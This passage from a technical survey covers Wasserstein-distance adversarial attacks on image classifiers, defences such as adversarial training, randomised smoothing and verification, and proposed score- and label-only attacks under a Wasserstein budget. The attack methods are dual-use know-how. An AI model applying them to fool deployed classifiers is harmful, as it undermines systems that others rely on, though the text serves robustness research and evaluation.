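Part of the original observation still holds for handwritten digits, because even a sparse attack has to move mass from the strokes, usually to nearby pixels. But most pixels in a photograph have some brightness, so an attacker under this threat model has little reason to follow outlines.

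### Attacks since 2020

Later attacks are mostly faster or easier to run, but there is no clear evidence that they are stronger at the same radius. *A Framework for Verification of Wasserstein Adversarial Robustness* (2021) runs PGD on flows, the amounts of mass that move from each pixel to its neighbours, instead of on images or full transport plans. In the six-pixel row from the previous section, the differences between the running totals were such flows, and adding them up gave the distance. An MNIST digit has only 1,512 pairs of pixels that share a side, far fewer than the entries in a full plan, and projecting the flows takes little compute.

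With both attacks limited to 30 iterations, the flow attack was about 160 times faster per image than the one by Wong and colleagues. It was also somewhat weaker, since its perturbations were about 1.2 times as large.

Subramanyam, in *Sinkhorn Adversarial Attack and Defense*, drops the requirement that the two images have equal total brightness. The attack uses unbalanced optimal transport, which penalises mismatches between the transport plan and either image's brightness rather than forbidding them. It reduced accuracy from 94.76% to 0% on CIFAR-10, and from 61.6% to 3.35% on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. It took 3.2 minutes to break an MNIST model, compared with 43 minutes for the attack by Hu and colleagues.

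These accuracies don't show that the attack is stronger within a given Wasserstein ball. Subramanyam notes that the distance isn't comparable with those of Wong and colleagues or Hu and colleagues. The corrected Wasserstein ball also rules out changes to total brightness, so an attacker who can make them has an extra option.

*Wasserstein Adversarial Examples on Univariant Time Series Data* (2023) applies the approach to sequences of measurements, where mass moves along the time axis. At matched perturbation scales, Wasserstein PGD usually succeeded more often than L-infinity PGD but took longer. One of these scales was a Wasserstein radius of 0.01, which produced L-infinity changes of at most 0.2. If the L-infinity attack had a budget of 0.2, it could have found every example that Wasserstein PGD found at this radius, so its lower success rate would suggest that it searched less effectively.

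Researchers now also use dual projection to test defences that weren't designed for Wasserstein attacks. *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (2022) uses it on CIFAR-10, alongside attacks based on JPEG compression, elastic distortion and perceptual similarity, to check whether models trained under L-p limits also resist other kinds of change.

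## Defences and guarantees against Wasserstein attacks

A defender can train a model on Wasserstein adversarial examples, or prove that no image within some radius changes the label. Researchers can measure the effect of training only with existing attacks, and the early Wasserstein attacks were weak. A proof holds against every attack within its radius, but the proofs published between 2019 and 2023 cover very small radii or very small networks.

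### Training on Wasserstein examples

Wong and colleagues used projected Sinkhorn inside the training loop, with PGD limited to 50 iterations per image to save time. A model trained at a single radius may resist attacks up to that radius but fail just beyond it, so they let the radius grow during each attack. On CIFAR-10, it started at 0.01 and grew by a factor of 1.5 every five iterations, up to 0.38, and the attack stopped at the first adversarial example.

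The defence raised accuracy under the paper's own attack, at a radius of 0.1, from 3% for an ordinary model to 76%. It also lowered accuracy on unchanged images from 94.7% to 80.7%.

Hu and colleagues then attacked the published CIFAR-10 model using larger steps and the full gradient instead of its sign. The table gives the model's accuracy under each attack.

| Radius × pixel count | 10 | 50 | 100 | 200 | 1,000 |
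|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original attack | 82% | 82% | 82% | 81% | 77% |
| Stronger attack | 68% | 35% | 20% | 9% | 0% |

At a listed value of 100, the original attack seemed to do no damage, while the stronger one left only 20% of images correctly classified. In the units of Wong and colleagues, 100 is a radius of about 0.033 or 0.011, depending on whether the pixel count includes the three colours. The smaller figure seems more likely because it would make the listed value of 1,000 about 0.11, and the 77% at that value would be close to the 76% that Wong and colleagues reported at 0.1.

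Wu and colleagues trained a new CIFAR-10 model with their Frank–Wolfe attack at a fixed radius of 0.005. They tested both models at that radius with three attacks.

| Attack used in training | No attack | Projected Sinkhorn | Dual projection | Frank–Wolfe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projected Sinkhorn | 81.7% | 81.0% | 42.2% | 41.2% |
| Frank–Wolfe | 82.6% | 80.1% | 56.8% | 62.6% |

The new model's lowest accuracy was 56.8%, and the old model's was 41.2%. Projected Sinkhorn hardly affected either model, and the old model was slightly more accurate against it.

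### When training on a weak attack backfires

The results on MNIST were worse. At a radius of 0.1, the model Wong and colleagues trained was 95.0% accurate under projected Sinkhorn but 1.1% accurate under dual projection. The ordinary MNIST model was 63.4% accurate under dual projection, so the training made the model easier to attack.

Wu and colleagues conclude that the model had overfitted to the attack used in training. Hu and colleagues suspected the same, and compared the overfitting to the sudden failures that can occur when a model trains on single-step gradient-sign attacks. It probably happens because projected Sinkhorn tends to spread brightness over many pixels and leave much of its budget unused. A model can learn to resist these faint blurs without learning to resist an attack that changes a few pixels a lot.

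Training on the stronger attack worked much better. The MNIST model that Wu and colleagues trained at a radius of 0.3 was still 59.7% accurate at 0.5, compared with 0.6% for the older model. Their training collapsed at radii of 0.4 and 0.5.

One strong attack may not be enough to expose a bad defence. The attack by Hu and colleagues needed about the same average radius as dual projection to fool the ordinary MNIST model. But on the defended model from Wong and colleagues, it left 39% of images correctly classified at a radius of 0.13, whereas dual projection would have left about 1%.

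Plotting accuracy against the attack radius gives another check. A larger Wasserstein ball contains every image in a smaller one, so a perfect attack cannot do worse at a larger radius. But when Wu and colleagues ran Frank–Wolfe on the older MNIST model, accuracy rose from 4.8% at a radius of 0.1 to 39.6% at 0.5. The cause was the final correction that removes pixel values above white. Without it, accuracy fell from 0.8% to zero.

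The accuracy curve for the CIFAR-10 model that Hu and colleagues trained on their own attack is also suspicious. Accuracy fell from 52% at a listed budget of 100 to 43% at 200, but was still 43% at 1,600. An eightfold increase in the budget should have produced some new adversarial examples. Changing the step size made almost no difference, and steps above 0.08 caused numerical errors. The attack may have stalled, in which case 43% overstates the model's robustness.

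### Models trained for L-infinity robustness

Wong and colleagues also attacked a CIFAR-10 model with a proven guarantee against L-infinity changes of up to 2/255. The model was only 66% accurate on unchanged images, but it was still 61% accurate under a Wasserstein attack with a radius of 0.1. On MNIST, the attack needed a much larger radius to cause the same loss of accuracy in a model with an L-infinity guarantee of up to 0.1 as in an ordinary model, although it eventually fooled the guaranteed model on every image. Rounding every pixel to black or white often stops small L-infinity attacks on MNIST, but it barely helped against the Wasserstein attack.

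All these results use the projected Sinkhorn attack. Neither Hu and colleagues nor Wu and colleagues report results for these models under their stronger attacks, so 61% is only an upper bound. The L-infinity model can't have overfitted to projected Sinkhorn, because its training never used that attack. But projected Sinkhorn made ordinary models look far more robust than they were, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

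The L-infinity proof covers almost none of the Wasserstein ball. Suppose all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image are 0.5, so its total brightness is 1,536. With a Wasserstein radius of ρ, the attacker can move at most 1,536·ρ units of brightness, and could move all of it to one pixel value. The guarantee therefore applies only if 1,536·ρ is at most 2/255, so ρ can be at most about 0.000005.

### Why per-pixel intervals fail

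Many robustness proofs start with an interval for each input value. Under an L-infinity budget of 0.01, a pixel at 0.50 can take any value from 0.49 to 0.51. The proof then computes the range of possible outputs for each layer in turn. If the correct class's lowest possible score is above every other class's highest possible score, no image within the budget can change the label.

Wong and colleagues point out that this fails for a Wasserstein ball, because moving a little mass a short distance can fill or empty any single pixel. In the grey 32 × 32 image from the section on the Wasserstein distance, turning one pixel white uses only 0.5 of the 51.2 that a radius of 0.1 allows. Emptying a pixel uses the same amount, so every pixel can reach both 0 and 1, and its interval has to be the full range.

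The budget allows about 100 such changes, but the image has 1,024 pixels. The intervals bound each pixel separately, without the shared budget, so the proof would have to cover every possible image, including an entirely black one. Shrinking the radius to 0.001 doesn't help, because that still allows any one pixel to be filled or emptied.

Some proof methods can account for the shape of the ball at the input. They need to find the allowed image that maximises a weighted sum of the pixels, and Wong and colleagues derived a simplified projected Sinkhorn algorithm for this. But these methods also use intervals to bound the network's hidden units, so the obstacle remains.

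### Wasserstein smoothing

*Wasserstein Smoothing* (Levine and Feizi, 2019) avoids intervals by describing each change as flows between neighbouring pixels, an approach the 2021 flow attack later used. In the row (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), a flow of 0.1 to the right across each border gives (0.4, 0.3, 0.3). This is the same as moving 0.1 units of mass by two pixels. Mass times distance is 0.2, which equals the sum of the two flows.

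This holds for any pair of images. The smallest total flow that turns one into the other equals their Wasserstein distance, if distance counts horizontal and vertical steps. The total flow is an L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of a list of numbers. Researchers already had a way to prove robustness to L1 changes, called randomised smoothing, and Levine and Feizi applied it to the flows:

1. Draw a random number for each flow from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and tails that shrink exponentially. Its standard deviation is σ.
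2. Apply these random flows to the image and classify the result.
3. Repeat with fresh noise many times, and return the most common label.

For example, random flows of 0.02 and −0.01 turn the row (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) into (0.48, 0.33, 0.19). The total brightness stays the same, but random flows can make some pixels negative.

Suppose an attacker changes the image with flows that add up to r. Adding noise to the changed image is the same as adding shifted noise to the original. Under Laplace noise, a total shift of r changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^(√2·r/σ). If a share p of noisy copies of the original get the winning label, then at least p·e^(−√2·r/σ) of noisy copies of the changed image get it too, and all other labels together get at most (1 − p)·e^(√2·r/σ). The label can't change as long as the first bound is larger than the second.

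Wong and colleagues measure distance in a straight line, so a diagonal move costs 1.41 instead of 2. A radius of ρ in their units therefore allows a total flow of up to √2·ρ. Substituting this for r gives the certified radius, within which the label provably stays the same:

ρ = (σ/4) · ln( p / (1 − p) )

With σ = 0.01 and p = 0.99, the certified radius is 0.0115. The argument uses only the labels, so it works for a network of any depth.

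### The certified radii

The defender has to estimate p from a limited number of noisy copies. Levine and Feizi used 10,000 per image, with 95% confidence. Even if all 10,000 copies get the same label, the defender can conclude only that p is at least 0.9997, which limits the certified radius to about 2σ.

The table gives the smoothed model's accuracy on unchanged images and the median certified radius, within which at least half of the test images provably keep the correct label. The last column is for noise added to each pixel separately, which Levine and Feizi tested only on MNIST.

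| Dataset | σ | Accuracy | Median radius, flow noise | Median radius, pixel noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.005 | 98.7% | 0.0101 | 0.0062 |
| MNIST | 0.01 | 98.0% | 0.0132 | 0.0053 |
| MNIST | 0.02 | 94.0% | 0.0095 | 0.0030 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.0001 | 83.4% | 0.000179 | – |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.0002 | 77.6% | 0.000223 | – |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.0005 | 68.8% | 0.000209 | – |

At σ = 0.005, the median on MNIST equals the limit of about 2σ, so the network classified all 10,000 noisy copies the same way for at least half the digits. More noise raises the limit but also makes the network misclassify more of the copies. The best median was 0.0132 on MNIST and 0.000223 on CIFAR-10. In a CIFAR-10 image with every value at 0.5, a radius of 0.000223 lets an attacker move 0.34 units of brightness by one pixel. The smallest radius Wu and colleagues used in their CIFAR-10 attacks was 0.001, more than four times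 larger.

Flow noise did better than pixel noise partly because it changes the total brightness of large regions less. In a square of k × k pixels, independent pixel noise gives the total brightness a variance of k²σ². Flows inside the square don't change its total, so only the 4k flows across its edge matter, and the variance is 4kσ². For a 10 × 10 square, the variance is 40σ² with flow noise and 100σ² with pixel noise. Flow noise disturbs single pixels more, but a region's total brightness may matter more for recognising a digit, for example if it shows whether a stroke is present.

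Levine and Feizi also tested the smoothed models against projected Sinkhorn. On MNIST, the smoothed models were more accurate than adversarially trained ones under small perturbations but less accurate under large ones. The median radius at which the attack succeeded was about a hundred times the median certified radius, partly because the attack is weak and partly because the proof is conservative. Unlike the accuracy under attack, the certified radii don't depend on projected Sinkhorn, so they also hold against dual projection and Frank–Wolfe.

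### Verifying a network directly

*A Framework for Verification of Wasserstein Adversarial Robustness* uses the same flows without adding noise. It fixes a reference image R and describes every other image by the flows δ that produce it from R:

x = R + A·δ

The matrix A contains only 1, −1 and 0, and it adds each flow to one pixel and subtracts it from the neighbour. If the network's first layer computes W·x + b, it can take flows as input instead when its weights are changed to W·A and its bias to W·R + b. The rest of the network stays the same. Any existing method for proving robustness to L1 changes then gives a guarantee for the Wasserstein ball.

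This avoids the problem with pixel intervals. Each unit in the first layer computes a weighted sum of the pixels. Moving mass between two neighbouring pixels changes that sum by the amount moved times the difference between their weights. A total flow of r can therefore change the sum by at most r times the largest difference between the weights of neighbouring pixels, however many pixels change.

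Some flows produce negative brightness, so a proof that covers all flows up to a given total covers more than it needs to. The framework can exclude these flows, and doing so raised the certified radius by a factor of about 1.6 in one test with a linear classifier. With this restriction, the certified radius is exact if the verifier is complete, meaning that it always determines whether an adversarial example exists. An incomplete verifier may give a radius that is too small, and its result also depends on the reference image, so the researchers tried six references and kept the largest radius for each digit.

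An incomplete verifier, tested on a three-layer MNIST network and 100 digits, certified a radius about four times that of a smoothed model with similar accuracy. But such verifiers scale very badly with depth, while smoothing doesn't depend on depth, so the result doesn't carry over to the deep networks used for photographs.

### Smoothing heart recordings

*Wasserstein Adversarial Examples on Univariant Time Series Data* tested smoothing on electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity. The flows run between neighbouring moments in time. Only one set of flows along this line turns one signal into another, and there are no diagonal moves, so the certificate doesn't lose a factor of √2.

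Smoothing still helped only a little. The researchers took recordings that had already fooled the classifier and counted how many the smoothed version classified correctly. Smoothing recovered some when the perturbation was small, but gained little once the Wasserstein distance passed about 0.06. Perturbations of that size were hard to see in the plotted signal. When the attack could also change individual values by up to 0.2, the gain was very small at every distance.

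With σ = 0.01, they also reported certified accuracy of 100% for radii below 0.01, falling as the radius grew to 0.1. They used only 100 noisy copies per recording, which at 95% confidence can prove a radius of at most about 0.012, even if the classifier gives every copy the same label. The larger radii therefore depend on treating an average over 100 copies as exact, which makes them weaker evidence than the image results.

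### Translation, rotation and blur

One motivation for the Wasserstein threat model was that L-p norms assign large distances to small shifts and rotations. Hu and colleagues tested whether their Wasserstein-trained models handle such changes better than ordinary models. The table gives each model's accuracy under the changes whose distances they had measured.

| Change | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, defended | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, defended |
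|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.9% | 92.8% | 94.8% | 84.4% |
| Translation, 5% | 97.8% | 91.2% | 94.5% | 84.0% |
| Translation, 10% | 85.8% | 82.3% | 94.5% | 84.0% |
| Translation, 20% | 48.3% | 49.3% | 93.6% | 81.7% |
| Rotation, 5° | 98.5% | 91.0% | 91.6% | 82.8% |
| Rotation, 10° | 97.7% | 88.7% | 86.6% | 81.3% |
| Rotation, 20° | 91.9% | 79.1% | 64.1% | 70.6% |
| Blur, 3 pixels | 98.6% | 88.0% | 35.1% | 69.5% |
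| Blur, 5 pixels | 93.1% | 75.1% | 17.8% | 35.1% |
| Blur, 7 pixels | 62.4% | 58.4% | 15.4% | 24.7% |

The defended model's only clear improvement was on blurred CIFAR-10 images. It also did better than the ordinary model on CIFAR-10 images rotated by 20°, but worse at smaller angles. Much of its disadvantage comes from lower accuracy on unchanged images. A 10° rotation lowered its accuracy by 3.1 percentage points, compared with 8.2 for the ordinary model, but the ordinary model still classified more of the rotated images correctly.

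The gain on blurred photographs may come from the training attack. Its entropy term favours spreading each pixel's brightness over its neighbours, as a blur does. This can't be the whole explanation, because the defended MNIST model did worse than the ordinary one on blurred digits.

One of the two explanations Hu and colleagues offer for the poor results is that adversarial training doesn't yet protect against a large enough radius. Natural changes usually move an image much further than the radii at which the defended models are reliable, so defences that work at larger radii might eventually cover them.

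The Wasserstein ball also allows too many kinds of change. A translation moves all the brightness in the same direction, while an attacker can move each pixel's brightness in whatever direction does most harm. On MNIST, a 5% translation has an average Wasserstein distance of 1.0, and the defended model was 91.2% accurate on the translated digits but 14% accurate against the attack at about the same radius. A defence for the whole ball therefore has to withstand changes far more harmful than a translation of the same size.

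Hu and colleagues consider training on shifted and rotated images an effective defence against those changes, but the defender has to know in advance which changes to expect. They also suggest narrowing the threat model to smoother movements, for example by limiting how much the direction and length of the moves vary across the image. This limit would always allow a pure translation, which has no such variation, but a rotation would use up some of the allowance because it moves opposite sides of the image in opposite directions. The limit isn't convex, so it is hard to add to existing projection algorithms.

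## Attacks that use only outputs under a Wasserstein budget

An attacker can obey a Wasserstein limit without knowing the model's weights, because the limit restricts the images the attacker may submit. But a literature search on images, text and 3D point clouds found no published attack that uses only scores or labels and enforces a Wasserstein budget on each input. The search didn't cover time series, so an example may exist. The methods proposed below combine published components. They are based on reasoning and arithmetic, and no experiments show how well they work.

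### The nearest published attacks

*Pixle* (Pomponi, Scardapane and Uncini, 2022) rearranges an image's own pixels, using a random search based on the model's confidence scores. Each trial copies a small patch of pixels to random positions and queries the model with the result. After up to 50 trials, the attack keeps the rearrangement that lowered the correct class's score most, then repeats from there. It fooled a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 on all 1,000 test images, with an average of 119 queries and 27 changed pixels. On an ImageNet ResNet-50, it succeeded 98.0% of the time, with 341 queries and 156 changed pixels.

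Copying one pixel over another changes the total brightness, which puts the image outside the Wasserstein ball. Pomponi and colleagues also describe a variant that swaps the two pixels, which preserves the total, but swapping distant pixels uses a lot of the Wasserstein budget. Two random positions in a 32 × 32 image are about 17 pixels apart on average. If the two pixels differ by 0.5 in every colour, swapping them uses about 25 units of mass times distance. When the image's values average 0.5, a radius of 0.005 allows only 7.7 units. Five swaps between neighbouring pixels with the same colour difference would fit, at 1.5 units each.

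*Shape-invariant 3D Adversarial Point Clouds* (2022) comes closer. It attacks 3D point clouds, which represent an object as a list of points. Its attack adapts SimBA, the random search that tests one direction at a time, by moving one point a distance s per step. It uses a surrogate model to choose which points to try first and in which direction. The paper limits the L2 size of the change to s√T after T steps. It doesn't mention a Wasserstein limit there, but one follows if each of the N points has mass 1/N. Each step then adds at most s/N to the Wasserstein-1 distance from the original cloud, so T steps add at most s·T/N.

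Other papers use related distances for different purposes. *Hard-Label Black-Box Attacks on 3D Point Clouds* (2024) reports the Chamfer distance, which averages the squared distance from each changed point to its nearest original point. Several changed points can share the same nearest point, so this isn't a transport cost. *Internal Wasserstein Distance for Adversarial Attack and Defense* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compares the patches in two images regardless of position, so swapping two patches doesn't change the distance. Its attack also needs the classifier's gradient. *Efficiently Attacking Memorization Scores* (2025) searches for images as far as possible from the original in Wasserstein distance.

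### Using an estimated gradient

The white-box attacks of Wu and colleagues use the model only to compute the loss gradient for each pixel. An attacker with confidence scores can estimate that gradient by perturbing the image in random directions and leave the rest of the algorithm unchanged. *A Frank-Wolfe Framework for Efficient and Effective Adversarial Attacks* (2018) already does this under L-p limits. Its black-box version of Frank–Wolfe, which moves part of the way towards the best allowed image in each round, mainly adds a gradient-estimation step to the white-box version.

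A Wasserstein limit adds computation to each step, all of it on the attacker's own machine. Finding the transport plan for a 224 × 224 colour photograph takes about 15 passes over 3.8 million entries and no queries. The probes can leave the Wasserstein ball as long as the final image is inside it.

The total number of queries could still rise, because the attack relies on differences between gradient values, which are harder to estimate accurately. Moving one unit of mass from pixel i to pixel j changes the loss by about g_j − g_i, where g is the gradient. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradient values, so much of the signal cancels in this subtraction, but the errors are nearly independent and don't cancel. If neighbouring values have a correlation of 0.5, their difference has the same variance as a single value, but the variance of its error doubles.

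For the same reason, the tile prior from the bandit attack is a poor fit. It gives every pixel in a tile the same estimated slope, so moving mass within the tile appears useless. With 6 × 6 tiles, five out of six neighbouring pairs are in the same tile.

An attacker could also avoid the projection by adding the Wasserstein distance to the objective as a penalty. *Towards Visual Distortion in Black-Box Attacks* (2020) penalizes a perceptual distance instead, in a score-based attack. The attacker can compute the penalty without querying the model, but would have to tune its weight to reach a given radius.

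### Distance along a straight line

Label-only attacks rely on binary search between a misclassified image and the original. This works under a Wasserstein limit too. Let x be the original, z a starting image with the same total brightness, and y a blend of the two:

y = (1 − t)·x + t·z, with t between 0 and 1

If the cost of moving mass is the distance it travels, then

W(x, y) = t·W(x, z)

To see why, suppose the attacker carries out only a share t of every move in an optimal plan from x to z. This produces y at a transport cost of t·W(x, z), and the remaining moves lead from y to z at a transport cost of (1 − t)·W(x, z). If another plan from x to y had a lower transport cost, the attacker could follow it and then make the remaining moves, reaching z for less than W(x, z). That is impossible because W(x, z) is the minimum.

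For example, the six-pixel rows (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0, 0, 0) and (0.5, 0, 0.5, 0, 0, 0) are 0.5 apart. The image halfway between them, (0.5, 0.25, 0.25, 0, 0, 0), is 0.25 from each. Levine and Feizi's flows between neighbouring pixels give the same result, because halving the change halves every flow.

The attacker therefore needs to solve only one transport problem for the whole line. If the starting image is at a distance of 4 and the label changes at t = 0.3, the boundary crossing is at 1.2. Every blend also stays within the valid pixel range. For Wasserstein distances of order 2, the distance isn't proportional to t. If the only change in z is that one bright pixel has moved, the halfway image is at 71% of the full distance instead of 50%.

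The starting image must have the same total brightness as the original. If it is too bright, the attacker can multiply all its values by a constant below 1. If it is too dark, the attacker can blend it with white, which raises the total without pushing any pixel above 1. For example, raising a 784-pixel digit from a total of 80 to 100 requires a blend with 2.8% white. For colour images, the attacker must match each channel separately. One query then shows whether the model still misclassifies the adjusted image.

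HopSkipJump, which estimates a direction from the labels of small random probes, needs two changes to work under a Wasserstein budget. First, it must subtract the mean from each random direction so that the values sum to zero and every probe and step preserves total brightness. Second, it must favour steps with the largest estimated gain per unit of transport. Otherwise, it would search for an image that is close in L2 distance but may be far away in Wasserstein distance.

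Ray search needs more computation than HopSkipJump. Each direction that Sign-OPT tests has its own transport cost, so 200 probes require solving 200 transport problems. HopSkipJump requires solving about one per round.

### Why SimBA and the Square Attack don't transfer directly

SimBA's simplest step changes one pixel value, and therefore the image's total brightness, by 0.2. This puts the image outside the Wasserstein ball, whatever the radius. A later step may restore the total, but SimBA does not ensure this.

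Its low-frequency version avoids this problem. Every wave except the constant one sums to zero, so adding it preserves total brightness as long as no pixel needs clipping. But the s√T bound of Guo and colleagues limits only the L2 size, and steps of the same L2 size can have very different transport costs. The table compares steps of L2 size 0.2 in one colour of a 224 × 224 photograph. If the photograph's values average 0.5, its total brightness is 75,264 and a radius of 0.005 allows 376 units of transport.

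| Step | Transport cost | Share of budget |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest horizontal wave | 2,876 | 764% |
| Highest horizontal wave | 20 | 5% |
| Move between two neighbouring pixels | 0.14 | 0.04% |

The lowest-frequency wave changes each pixel very little but moves brightness across much of the picture. The low frequencies that reduce the number of queries under an L2 limit therefore use up the most budget under a Wasserstein limit.

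The Square Attack has a similar problem. The pseudocode in *Square Attack* (2019) projects each proposed image back into the allowed L-p ball, and an attacker could use a Wasserstein projection instead. But the first squares on a large photograph are about 50 pixels wide. Brightening one by 0.05 in one colour requires 125 units of mass from outside the square, which must travel at least 8 pixels on average. Mass times distance is then over 1,000, nearly three times the budget at a radius of 0.005, so the projection would undo most of the change.

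### A random search that moves mass

A closer replacement for SimBA uses pairs of neighbouring pixels as its directions. In this version, s is the amount of mass per move. The attacker draws an unused pair of pixels that share a side, in one colour channel, and moves s units from one to the other. As in SimBA, the attacker keeps the move if the correct class's score falls and otherwise tries the opposite direction. The search stops when the label changes or the budget runs out.

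Before each query, the attacker checks that the sending pixel has at least s units and that the receiving pixel has room for them, so invalid moves use no queries.

Take the four-pixel grey image (0.20, 0.60, 0.40, 0.80), with s = 0.1 and a bagel score of 0.70. The scores are again invented.

| Move tried | Resulting image | Bagel score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| pixel 2 to pixel 3 | (0.20, 0.50, 0.50, 0.80) | 0.63 | keep |
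| pixel 3 to pixel 4 | (0.20, 0.50, 0.40, 0.90) | 0.66 | reject |
| pixel 4 to pixel 3 | (0.20, 0.50, 0.60, 0.70) | 0.52 | keep |

The total brightness is 2.0 throughout. The two kept moves cost 0.2 units, which corresponds to a radius of 0.1.

Each move travels one pixel, so after T kept moves

W(x, x′) ≤ s·T

where W is the total transport cost before any division by the image's brightness. For an image with a total mass of 100, a radius of 0.1 allows 10 units. With s = 0.1, the budget therefore covers at least 100 moves. It may cover more, because some moves combine into a cheaper route. Moving mass one pixel right and then one pixel down costs 0.2 in two steps, but only 0.14 along the diagonal.

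Each move changes two pixels by 0.1. If no two moves share a pixel, the L2 size after 100 moves is

√(100 × (0.1² + 0.1²)) = √2 ≈ 1.41

Moves that share pixels can produce a change with a larger L2 size than separate moves. Moving 0.1 from each of four neighbours to the same pixel gives an L2 size of 0.45, compared with 0.28 for four separate moves of 0.1.

The step size also plays a different role than in SimBA. Suppose each kept move lowers the score by m·s on average. A total drop of R then takes R/(m·s) moves and costs at most

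s · R/(m·s) = R/m

Halving the step size doubles the number of moves and leaves the transport cost unchanged, whereas in SimBA it made the final change smaller. As long as the score falls roughly in proportion to s, the attacker should use large moves because they require fewer queries.

### Full pixels, empty pixels and too many moves

Large moves are often impossible in images of handwritten digits, because black pixels have no mass to send and white pixels can't receive any. Clipping doesn't help, because it changes the total brightness. *A Framework for Verification of Wasserstein Adversarial Robustness* notes that a random set of flows has almost no chance of giving a valid MNIST image. Checking one move at a time avoids invalid images, but it leaves few usable pixel pairs outside the strokes.

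Photographs have more usable pairs, but each move is small compared with the image. Using the whole budget at a radius of 0.005 would take at least 3,763 moves of 0.1 on the 224 × 224 photograph, and at least as many queries. A 32 × 32 colour image would need about 77 moves.

Random moves also waste budget. The small image has 5,952 neighbouring pairs, counting each colour separately. If the effects of the moves followed a Gaussian distribution, the best 77 moves would lower the score about 3.5 times as much as 77 random ones, even if the attacker chose the better direction for each random pair. A white-box attack can find the best moves from the gradient. An attacker who sees only scores could save budget by rejecting moves that lower the score only slightly, but this would take more queries. Testing several parallel moves together would save queries, but one move that raises the score could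 hide the benefit of the others.

### An experiment to test the idea

A first test could use the standard CIFAR-10 model that Wu and colleagues attacked, with 1,000 correctly classified images and radii of 0.001, 0.002 and 0.005. Comparing the output-only attacks with their white-box attack with exact projection on the same images would show how much less effective attacks are without the gradient.

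Two more baselines would help explain the results. The first would make random neighbouring moves without using the scores, to show whether the queries help. The second would run SimBA with zero-sum directions and then blend its result back towards the original until it fits the budget, to show whether a method designed for Wasserstein distance is necessary. The straight-line property makes this blending easy, and one more query checks the label of the blended result.

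Researchers should report the success rate, the number of queries and the size of the change, measured by the Wasserstein distance. Success rates at 100, 1,000 and 10,000 queries would show how much a query limit reduces success, and the query totals should include failed attacks. Researchers should also check the distance for every final image with an exact transport solver, and confirm that the image meets the conditions on total brightness and pixel range that Hu and colleagues added to the threat model.

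Running the same test on defended models would check their robustness without gradients, as the Square Attack does under L-p limits. If random mass moves lowered a defended model's accuracy further than gradient-based attacks did, the gradient-based evaluation would have overstated the model's robustness. Otherwise, the search might be too weak, so the ordinary model's results would be needed to interpret the failure.
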